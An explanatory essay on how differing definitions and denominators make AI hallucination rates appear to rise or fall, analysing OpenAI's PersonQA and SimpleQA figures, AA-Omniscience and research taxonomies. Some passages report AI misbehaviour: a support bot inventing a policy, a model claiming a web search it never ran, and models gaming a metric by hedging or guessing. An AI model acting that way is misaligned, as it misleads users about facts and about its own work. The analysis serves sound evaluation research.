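# How the definition of hallucination changes whether AI hallucination rates appear to be rising

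## The claim that newer models hallucinate more

A hallucination is an error that a language model states as though it were correct, such as an invented court case or the wrong birthday for a real person. Researchers and companies track the problem with a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions, answers, claims or summaries that a test marks as hallucinated. But different tests count quite different errors as hallucinations. This matters a lot when someone compares last year's model with this year's and concludes that the rate has gone up.

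The claim that newer models hallucinate more became widely known in May 2025 through a New York Times article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse*. The article opened with a support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, that told customers about a nonexistent policy limiting them to one computer. Some customers cancelled their accounts over it. Most of the article's statistical evidence came from OpenAI. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own set of questions about public figures, its new o3 model hallucinated 33% of the time and the smaller o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. The article also cited Vectara, a startup that has models summarise news articles and checks the summaries for invented material. The rates Vectara measured had risen for some models of the same kind.

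New Scientist reported the same trend that month and noted that "hallucination" can also refer to an answer that is true but irrelevant to the question, or one that ignores an instruction. PersonQA tests whether answers about people are correct, so its hallucination rate doesn't cover these other meanings.

OpenAI (2025) had published the numbers on April 16 in the system card for o3 and o4-mini (a system card is the safety document that a company releases alongside a model). It wrote that it had expected o4-mini to do badly, since smaller models have less world knowledge. The gap between o1 and o3 was harder to explain. OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", which gave it more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and said that the cause needed more research. When the Times asked, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that "hallucinations are not inherently more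 prevalent in reasoning models", and added that OpenAI was working to reduce the higher rates in these two.

Some readers thought the press had made too much of the increase. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the jump from 16% to 33% interesting but doubted it deserved dozens of headlines, partly because OpenAI had shared so little about what PersonQA contains. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), an interviewee who disputed the Times article argued that a model like o3 will hallucinate more because "it's going to take more swings at the plate". This is close to OpenAI's own explanation and seems reasonable, though the extra wrong answers are still wrong. It suggests that a good part of the rise could come from a model attempting more questions rather than knowing less.

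A year later, press coverage had shifted. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) acknowledged that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but raised the concern that their remaining errors had become more convincing and that people would stop checking.

### How a model answers and how a test marks it

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next, a skill it learns from huge amounts of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why models trained this way make factual errors. Nothing in the training text is labeled "true" or "false". Spelling follows regular patterns, so a large model rarely gets it wrong, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has seldom or never seen it in training can only produce a plausible date. When the researchers asked a widely used chatbot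 for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who is one of them, it gave three different wrong titles.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI does this with reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. All three models in the PersonQA comparison are reasoning models, which is easy to miss in the news coverage. Because these include o1, which had the low rate of 16%, the comparison alone can't show that reasoning raised the rate.

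Testers compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the results. The grader that does the scoring may be a person, a specialised classifier or, very often, another language model that labels each output as hallucinated or not.

On a factual question with one right answer, the three main outcomes are that the model is right, is wrong, or abstains by declining to answer or admitting that it doesn't know. OpenAI gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of about four thousand short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the two by correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

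### Four choices behind any rate

Suppose a user pastes in a town council's press release about a bridge and asks for a two-sentence summary. The model writes three sentences containing four claims: the bridge opened in 1932, it has two lanes, it will close for repairs in March, and its frame is steel. The frame is in fact steel, but only the first three claims appear in the press release.

One tester can score this answer as hallucinated and another can score it as clean without either making a mistake, because they have made different choices about which errors count, what to divide the number of errors by, which tasks to set, and who grades the answers.

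The definition of hallucination determines which errors a tester counts in the summary. A tester who counts only fabrication, meaning false statements about the world presented as true, finds none. OpenAI's definition in *Why language models hallucinate* is similarly narrow ("plausible but false statements"). A tester who counts unfaithfulness, meaning statements that the supplied text contradicts or doesn't support, will mark the steel frame as a hallucination even though it is true. A tester who counts non-compliance, including answers that miss the question or break an instruction, will mark the third sentence as an error even if it is accurate.

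The hallucination rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. Suppose the steel frame counts as a hallucination. One claim in four is then wrong, so the rate per claim is 25%, but the rate per answer is 100% because the only answer contains a hallucination. Longer answers widen this gap, since each added claim is another chance for the answer to contain a hallucination.

Closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory without search or documents, raise a different problem because the model may abstain. Three common ways to calculate a hallucination rate handle these abstentions differently, and OpenAI's SimpleQA figures are enough to calculate all three.

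| Rate | Wrong answers divided by | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on all questions | all questions asked | 75% | 26% |
| Error rate on attempts | questions the model tried to answer | 76% | 54% |
| Guessing rate | all questions not answered correctly, abstentions included | 99% | 33% |

The newer model does better in every row, but its lead is much smaller when only attempted questions are counted. It's easy to construct a case where the newer model does worse on one measure. For example, an old model might get 50 out of 100 questions right, get 20 wrong and abstain on 30, while a new one gets 80 right, gets 15 wrong and abstains on 5. The error rate on all questions falls from 20% to 15%, but the guessing rate rises from 40% (20 out of 50) to 75% (15 out of 20). A journalist could truthfully report that the hallucination rate had nearly doubled, even though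 the new model makes fewer errors and answers far more questions correctly.

One current leaderboard, the testing company Artificial Analysis' closed-book benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, uses the guessing rate. It defines its "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct. It also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, the model gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its guessing rate is around 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest guessing rate on the board, at 8%. A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing very much, provided that it abstains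 when it doesn't know the answer.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as how the rate is calculated. If the tester had asked the model to describe the bridge from memory, without the press release, there would have been no text for the answer to stray from, and the steel frame would have counted as a correct fact. When Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores dropped. It attributes the drop to the change of questions, not to any decline in the models, soplotting the old and new scores together would show a deterioration that never happened. OpenAI describes PersonQA as one of the evaluations that "aim to elicit hallucinations", so o3's 33% on it is a poor guide to how often the model made errors in ordinary use.

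A program that grades the summary by checking each claim against the press release will flag the steel frame. A resident of the town may well accept that detail as a benign addition, meaning one that is absent from the source but true and acceptable to a reader. A language model used as the grader could do either, depending on its instructions. Companies also revise their graders over time. In the August 2026 update to its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that graders, datasets and other details of measurement change, so readers should generally not compare scores across system cards. The set-up can change the reported rate even within one launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back in about a day.

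This last worry applies less to the comparison of o1 with o3 than to most, because OpenAI published both results in one table, for the same benchmark. The rise on PersonQA was real, but this comparison doesn't show how far it extends beyond that benchmark.

### What "rising" could mean

Whether hallucination rates appear to be rising also depends on which models one compares. The Times article made the natural comparison between each company's new models and its previous ones. The rate did rise from o1 to o3, but the direction can change with the next release. On SimpleQA, the rate fell steeply from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini within the same year. Comparing a single pair of models shows the effect of one product decision, and a longer series is needed to establish a trend.

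Someone who can choose freely among models will care more about the best one available. A new model that hallucinates more doesn't raise the lowest available rate as long as the older model remains available. Among the three models in OpenAI's table, the lowest PersonQA hallucination rate was 16% both before and after o3's release. That rate would rise only if companies withdrew their more reliable models and replaced them with less reliable ones. This does happen, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Which model is best also depends on the measure. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest guessing rate, at 4%.

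The most relevant model for the public is probably the one people typically use, and in spring 2025 that was almost never o3. That August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had grown from under 1% to 7%, and the share of subscribers to the paid Plus plan from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025). Before that growth, more than 99% of free users on a given day used only ordinary models such as GPT-4o, so the o3 figures had little to do with the answers they got. The amount of reasoning still differs between some tests and everyday use. In 2026 OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to reflect "the vast majority of usage", and its capability tests at the highest.

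For these everyday models, the reported rates are falling. In May, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own count, the newer model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on prompts about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced another change of default. On a similar mix of prompts, GPT-5.6 Luna, the new model for free users, gave about 62% fewer responses containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for paying users, gave 68% fewer.

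These results can't be combined to show that errors in the default model fell by more than four fifths in a few months, because the May figure counts claims and the August one counts whole responses. A model can improve much faster on one measure than on the other, for instance by writing shorter answers. Both figures are also relative reductions, on prompts that OpenAI chose, and a reduction of 62% doesn't show how many responses still contain an error. OpenAI has since changed the default models again. In October it began giving free users GPT-6 Luna and paying users GPT-6 Sol, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), and on November 23 it started replacing the paid model with GPT-6.2 Sol, according to MacRumors (2026).

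## What different definitions count as a hallucination

Before ChatGPT appeared, computer scientists wrote about hallucination mostly in programs that summarise articles, translate sentences or turn tables into prose. These programs work from a source, so researchers judged their output against it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition from this period: generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

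Ji and colleagues split hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a summary's claim that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article never mentions this. Such additions may well be true, and Ji and colleagues accept that they can even make a text more informative. But they note that most researchers treated additions with caution because nobody can check them against the source.

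Under this definition, it therefore doesn't matter whether a statement is true. The steel frame in the bridge summary is an extrinsic hallucination, while a summary that repeats a mistake in the press release contains no hallucination. Users can sometimes get a language model to recite real email addresses and phone numbers that it memorised in training, and Ji and colleagues class even this as hallucination because the details don't come from the user's input.

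A definition that depends on a source is hard to apply to a closed-book question, which comes without one. According to the survey, question-answering research had no standard definition of hallucination in 2022 and mostly used world knowledge as the source. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) reported that recent work on language models used "hallucination" only for false or unverifiable statements, which excludes true, verifiable details such as the steel frame.

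### Adding facts and instructions

Two other surveys from the autumn of 2023 kept the source in the definition but broadened it. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed three types. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from what the user supplied, such as a summary that renames the user's friend Hill as Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts something the model wrote earlier, such as an answer that first names the head of the NBA as Adam Silver and later calls him Stern, his predecessor's name. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established world knowledge or can't be verified by it, such as a wrong name for the mother of a medieval Portuguese king.

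Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in the revised version, published in a journal, that the user's input has two parts, the instruction and the material to work on. An answer that conflicts with either part is input-conflicting, so the category includes both a wrong name in a summary and an answer that misreads what the user wanted. Some researchers who borrowed the scheme have strongly emphasized the misreading. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) gives the example of a user who asks how many times the letter t occurs in "Artificial Intelligence" and gets a description of the branches of AI research. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) used a language model to sort errors into the three types, with instructions that described the input-conflicting type as "the model does not answer the question". That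 description covers the true but irrelevant answer that New Scientist mentioned.

Zhang and colleagues also list problems that they don't count as hallucinations: ambiguous answers, incomplete answers, social bias, and declining to answer a question that the model could have answered. If a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies "The capital of a European country", they call the reply ambiguous. But this reply fails to answer the question, just as the description of AI research does, and a grader could easily put either one under the other heading. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about statements that nobody can verify, but they count all of them as fact-conflicting for the sake of a clear standard, even though that includes things like a proposed idea for a research paper.

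Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided hallucinations into two main types. One of these, factuality hallucination, covers statements that contradict verifiable facts, such as crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and statements that nobody can verify, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. It also includes exaggerations.

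Faithfulness hallucination has three subtypes. Context inconsistency is a conflict with material the user supplied. It seems to include unsupported additions too, since Huang and colleagues give the example of a summary that describes a Dr. Kim as South Korean when the article contains only the name. Logical inconsistency is a contradiction within the answer, such as correctly reaching 2x = 8 and then concluding that x = 3. Instruction inconsistency is a failure to do what the user asked. In their example, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies in English that the capital is Paris, which counts as a hallucination even though it is true. The subtype covers only unintentional departures from harmless instructions, so a refusal on safety grounds doesn't count.

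*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey from February 2026, still uses this division and places conflicts with instructions under faithfulness. *HAD* (2025), which introduces models for detecting hallucinations, divides them more finely, into 11 categories. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) counts confusion about dates and even ethical violations as hallucinations.

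The US government's definition is also broad. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). The document's opening list of risks gives a much narrower definition, "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The fuller definition two pages later adds outputs that "diverge from the prompts or other input", which need not be false, and outputs that contradict the model's earlier statements.

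### Consistency with the training data

Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung, who worked on the 2022 survey, also helped write *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the definition had drifted too far towards factual accuracy. *HalluLens* defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the model's training data or the user's input. It treats accuracy about the world, which it calls "factuality", as a separate problem that needs its own tests.

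In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The right answer is Paris, but they don't count "Tokyo" as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data. In another, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model replies "Paris", which is true, but they count it as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. They define extrinsic hallucinations as statements that the training data doesn't support, such as a confident description of a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist.

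In 2022, "extrinsic" described a statement that nobody could verify from the supplied text, but in this paper it describes one that is inconsistent with the training data. The recited phone number was a hallucination under the 2022 definition because it was missing from the input. It matches the training data, so it would not be an extrinsic hallucination under the newer definition.

Bang and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, what counts as a fact can be hard to settle and is sometimes controversial, whereas a given model's training data and input are fixed. Second, the remedies differ. A model that abstains when unsure hallucinates less without knowing any more, while giving a model access to documents adds knowledge. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same separation and traces the argument to earlier work by Augenstein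 and colleagues.

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues build test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. In practice, their test compares short answers with an encyclopedia, much as a factuality test would. Their definition also excludes some errors that most people would want to catch. They don't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if the statement is a popular myth.

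### Confident errors only

The most recent definition, from *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), counts an incorrect response as a hallucination only if it is confident, meaning that it doesn't explicitly express uncertainty. Many earlier definitions required only that an error be plausible. Kim, Gal and colleagues argue that plausibility is no longer a useful distinction, because today's models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. A confident error is also more dangerous than a hedged one because it gives the reader no reason to check.

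They then divide wrong answers with a re-elicitation test. The tester asks the same question again in other ways, by paraphrasing it, changing the instruction that goes with it or changing how much randomness the model uses in choosing words. None of these changes may add a hint. If the model gets the original question right, there is nothing to label. If it doesn't, the question gets one of three labels:

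- *Semantic illusion*: at least one of the other versions produces the correct answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: no version produces the correct answer, and in at least one the model abstains or says that it is unsure.
- *Confabulation*: every version produces a wrong answer, with no sign of uncertainty.

Semantic illusions and confabulations are hallucinations in this scheme, and expressed uncertainty isn't. Suppose a model says that the bridge opened in 1941, but gives the correct year, 1932, when the user asks when the bridge first carried traffic. The error was a semantic illusion, and the model could already reach the right answer. The name comes from a psychology experiment. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it means filling gaps in memory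 with false stories that the patient believes.

Because each label depends on the answers to all versions of the question, it can conflict with the plain definition. If a model confidently answers 1941 to the original question, never gets the date right, and says "I don't know" to a single paraphrase, the label is "expressed uncertainty", even though the user received a confident error. Conversely, a model that abstains on the original question and answers a paraphrase correctly gets the label "semantic illusion", which counts as a hallucination, even though the model may never have stated anything false.

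Kim and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on closed-book questions. With three instructions that asked only for a short answer, 62% of the questions they labelled were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. They then added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions changed little, to 64%. The extra instruction reduced the share labelled as hallucination, which combines semantic illusions and confabulations, from 98% to 68%.

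Whether a hallucination is labeled a confabulation or a semantic illusion also depends on how many paraphrases of the question are tested. Testing more can change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model can't produce the answer under any wording. They found that labels become fairly stable at about ten paraphrases. It would still be generous to say that the model knows the answer when it has a semantic illusion, because on the typical question with that label, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%.

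There is decent evidence that the distinction is real. The researchers ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, showing each method only the original question. Among methods that rely on measures of uncertainty, corrections succeeded for about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations. The detectors in this group also gave their highest average hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty, which the new definition doesn't count as hallucination. Results varied widely between methods, and the study tested only two small models, but the gap in correction held for both models and both sets of instructions.

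Kim and colleagues also checked how other researchers define hallucination, using 91 papers about text that had the word in their titles and were published at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a supplied text and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Some of this sorting is debatable. For example, they placed the HalluLens paper under "any factual error", although its main argument is that factual error and hallucination are different things. But moving a few papers between groups wouldn't give any definition a majority.

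Their survey of 24 first authors on hallucination papers suggests that the disagreement is partly habit. Before seeing the new scheme, 23 of the 24 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but a gap between 23 and 4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

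### Eight hard cases

To show how the definitions differ, the cases below apply several of them to the same answers about the bridge from the earlier example, which opened in 1932 and has two lanes.

1. Invented date: asked from memory when the bridge opened, the model answers 1941.
2. True fact absent from the source: the model's summary of the press release adds that the frame is steel.
3. Faithful summary of a false source: the press release wrongly gives 1923 as the opening date, and the summary repeats it.
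4. True answer to another question: asked when the bridge will close for repairs, the model correctly gives the number of lanes.
5. Wrong language: the user requests an answer in French, and the model gives the right answer in English.
6. Hedged wrong guess: asked from memory when the bridge opened, the model answers that it isn't sure but perhaps in 1941.
7. Invented tool result: the model gives a wrong traffic count and attributes it to a web search that it never ran.
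8. Outdated fact: builders widened the bridge to four lanes after the model's training data ended, and the model still answers two.

| Case | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | NIST | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Invented date | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. True fact absent from the source | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not covered |
| 3. Faithful summary of a false source | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not covered |
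| 4. True answer to another question | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Wrong language | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| 6. Hedged wrong guess | Depends | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Invented tool result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Outdated fact | Depends | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts follow the wording of each definition, and a few could be reversed. "Depends" means the answer counts as a hallucination only if the tester accepts world knowledge as the source. The last column counts any confident incorrect response, without the re-elicitation test. Kim and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover summaries because they work with questions that have a known correct answer. Their scheme treats the number of lanes as an error because it doesn't match the expected answer, while a correct date in the wrong language presumably does match.

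Only the invented tool result is a hallucination under all five definitions. On a test made up of these eight answers, the hallucination rate would be 100% under Huang and colleagues' definition and could be as low as 25% under Ji and colleagues'. Four answers are clearly hallucinations under Bang and colleagues' definition and four under Kim and colleagues', but only the invented date and the invented tool result are in both groups.

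The false press release shows a problem with combining truth and faithfulness in one definition. Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, a summary that repeats the wrong date is a factuality hallucination, and a summary that corrects it without comment is a context inconsistency. The model can avoid both only by leaving out the date or pointing out the mistake. A test that uses this scheme needs a rule for which error takes priority, and two testers who choose different rules will get different rates from the same summaries.

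The choice of definition can also determine whether a new model appears to have improved. Suppose a company retrains a model on more recent text and changes nothing else. The model will give fewer outdated answers, so its hallucination rate will fall under four of the definitions but not under the one in HalluLens. Ji and colleagues' definition is among the four only if world knowledge is the source. If the company instead trains the model to hedge its guesses, the rate falls under Kim and colleagues' definition but doesn't change under Huang and colleagues'.

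### Whether the definition should be narrow or broad

The main argument for a narrow definition is that readers notice some errors more easily than others. A user who asked for French and got English sees the mistake at once, but a false date looks just like a true one. Zhang and colleagues, whose own scheme is broad, give this as one reason most current benchmarks focus on factual errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a questionnaire about how reliable users find a model, argues similarly that a cautious error that the reader discounts does far less harm than a confident one that the reader acts on. The usual schemes give both the same label. A narrow definition also helps developers, because invented facts and ignored instructions probably need different remedies.

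A company can score well under a narrow definition, though, without making its model more useful. If only confident errors count, a model that opens every answer with "I'm not sure, but" has a hallucination rate of zero, and readers would soon learn to ignore the phrase. Narrow definitions can also leave out whole areas of use. NIST warns that a faulty summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis, and a test of closed-book questions would not detect that kind of error.

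Supporters of a broad definition point to how people use these systems. Huang and colleagues argue that the older categories suited programs built for one task, whereas people now expect a general-purpose assistant to follow instructions of every kind. *HAD* justifies its 11 categories by saying that they cover a wider range of situations. A broad definition makes sense for someone deciding whether to use a model at all, who has reason to care about every way it can fail, including failing to follow instructions (non-compliance).

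A broad definition is useful as a checklist of what to test, but the more it covers, the harder it is to interpret a change in a single overall rate. If Cossio's whole list went into one rate, a fall from 10% to 8% could mean that a model invents fewer facts, or that it invents more facts but commits fewer ethical violations.

The narrow definition seems better for judging whether hallucination is getting worse, provided that testers report the errors it leaves out separately, as Kim and colleagues also recommend for their own labels. People who read that newer models hallucinate more will assume that the models are making more things up, and a count of confident false statements comes closest to measuring that. The training-data definition is less suited to this purpose because a driver who is told that a four-lane bridge has two lanes is misinformed whether the answer came from old data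 or was made up, although a developer may want to know which it was.

### The dispute over the word

Some critics would drop the word. The linguist Emily Bender objects that "hallucination" suggests a language model perceives things and has experiences, and that it makes light of a symptom of serious mental illness. Hicks and colleagues raised a related objection in 2024. As Müller and colleagues summarise it, a model is indifferent to the truth, so it makes no sense to describe it as misperceiving something.

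In computer vision, "hallucination" originally had a positive sense and described programs that filled in missing detail in an image. Ji and colleagues point out that a psychological hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real, and that hallucinated text likewise seems natural and well grounded until someone checks it. But this comparison works only from the side of the reader, who finds the text convincing. It doesn't require the model to perceive anything.

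Bender's objection about perception seems correct. A model produces true and false sentences by the same process of predicting words, so a hallucination rate counts outputs that fail a check against the world, a supplied text or an instruction, not malfunctions inside the model. Whoever measures the rate has to choose which of these to check against.

Replacing the word "hallucination" has proved difficult. In a survey of researchers that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred "fabrication", but NIST records complaints that this word also attributes human traits to software. NIST's own choice, "confabulation", comes from the study of patients with memory disorders, so it is open to much the same objection. It also has two technical meanings, since NIST's definition includes any output that strays from the prompt, while Kim and colleagues use the word for a confident error that persists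 however the question is rephrased.

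## False answers to factual questions without sources

Fabrication is easiest to count when a question has one short answer that anyone can look up. Closed-book tests use only such questions. The model has no supplied text to misreport, so an answer that contradicts the answer key is a false statement about the world. These tests therefore come closest to showing whether newer models make more things up. But they cover only a small part of what people use models for, and they miss false statements a model makes about its own situation, such as claiming to have run a search.

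Most of the published figures come from OpenAI's SimpleQA and PersonQA and from AA-Omniscience. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a harder test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from contract law to programming languages. They used an automated program to draw the questions from authoritative publications and to reword or discard vague ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. They also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was difficult.

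The difficulty of the questions has a large effect on the rates. OpenAI's paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al.) argues that, after initial training, the share of arbitrary facts a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appeared only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A test built from obscure facts will produce a high error rate for almost any model that doesn't abstain, so a 40% rate on such a test doesn't mean that 40% of everyday answers are false.

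### Correct, wrong and abstained

Graders mark each response as correct, wrong or an abstention, but some responses don't fit neatly into these categories. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per ton. An answer of 28.0 is wrong, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" is an abstention. An answer of 25 is accurate but not precise enough, so they add a fourth grade, "partially correct", for such answers. They count a response as an abstention only if it gives no answer. A response that expresses uncertainty but suggests 28.0 would presumably be graded as wrong, even though some definitions in the previous section would not count it as a hallucination. OpenAI's paper calls its own three categories a "false trichotomy" because they ignore how serious an error is and how much uncertainty the response expressed.

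Results also depend on what the tester tells the model about abstaining. Jackson and colleagues tell every model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Some models guess despite such instructions. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

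Each of the three rates from the first section measures a different chance. If *c* is the number of correct answers, *w* the number of wrong ones and *a* the number of abstentions, they are:

- Error rate on all questions: *w* / (*c* + *w* + *a*). This is the chance that asking a question produces a false answer.
- Error rate on attempts: *w* / (*c* + *w*). This is the chance that an answer is false, given that the model gave one.
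- Guessing rate: *w* / (*w* + *a*). This is the chance that the model gives a false answer when it doesn't produce the right one.

The error rate on attempts matters most to a user who has already received an answer. The guessing rate better describes how the model behaves when it lacks the answer, but it can rise simply because the model learns more. Suppose a model answers 47 of 100 questions correctly and 16 incorrectly, and abstains on 37. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on and nothing else changes, its error rate on all questions stays at 16% and its error rate on attempts falls from 25% to 19%, but its guessing rate rises from 30% to 48%.

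### From o1 to o3

The starting figures in that example are o1's results on PersonQA. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gives each model's accuracy and hallucination rate but not its abstention rate. If both figures are shares of all questions, the rest are presumably abstentions, perhaps with a few answers that the grader couldn't classify.

This is an inference, and it is somewhat uncertain because the card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on "attempted answers". Accuracy and the hallucination rate can't both be shares of attempts, because they would then add up to 100%, and o1's figures on PersonQA add up to 63%. The hallucination rate alone could be a share of attempts. But on SimpleQA, o4-mini's accuracy was 20% and its hallucination rate was 79%, which leaves 1% for abstentions. OpenAI later published the same abstention rate for o4-mini on that test. If the 79%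 were a share of attempts, o4-mini would have abstained on about 5% of questions.

On that reading, the results look like this:

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong (error rate on all questions) | Abstained (inferred) | Error rate on attempts | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
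| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

All three rates rose from o1 to o3 on PersonQA, so the increase appears whichever denominator is used, but its size varies a lot. The error rate on all questions doubled, the error rate on attempts rose by less than 50%, and the guessing rate rose to more than 2.5 times its o1 level.

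The guessing rate rose partly because o3 knew more of the answers. It failed to answer 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 53% for o1. If o3 had answered 16% of the questions wrong, as o1 did, the guessing rate would still have risen from 30% to 39%. The rest of the increase, from 39% to 80%, comes from o3's additional wrong answers.

The guessing rate can be misleading on its own, as the comparison between o3 and o4-mini shows. o3 has the worse guessing rate, at 80% against 75%, but it is clearly better by the other two measures. In every hundred questions, it got 23 more right and 15 fewer wrong. Its answers seem better for anyone who doesn't value an abstention more than a correct answer.

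The change from o1 to o3 made much less difference on SimpleQA, where the error rate on attempted questions rose from 48% to 51%. OpenAI describes the effect of o3's extra claims there as minor. One likely reason is that o1 already attempted 91% of the SimpleQA questions, so o3 could answer few that o1 had not, whereas o1 had abstained on more than a third of the PersonQA questions.

On both PersonQA and SimpleQA, most of o3's additional answers were wrong. On PersonQA, o3 attempted 29 more questions per hundred than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. On SimpleQA, it attempted 9 more per hundred, with 2 more right and 7 more wrong. These are net changes, since o3 may also have missed some questions that o1 got right. They are also approximate, because OpenAI rounded the published figures to whole percentages, and the SimpleQA gain of 2 could easily be 1 or 3. Still, neither test supports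 the view that o3 answered more questions but was equally reliable.

### Scoring with a penalty for wrong answers

Whether 12 more right answers are worth 17 more wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains instead of guessing. OpenAI's researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though under its scoring guide an abstention might still have scored lower than an answer with mistakes.

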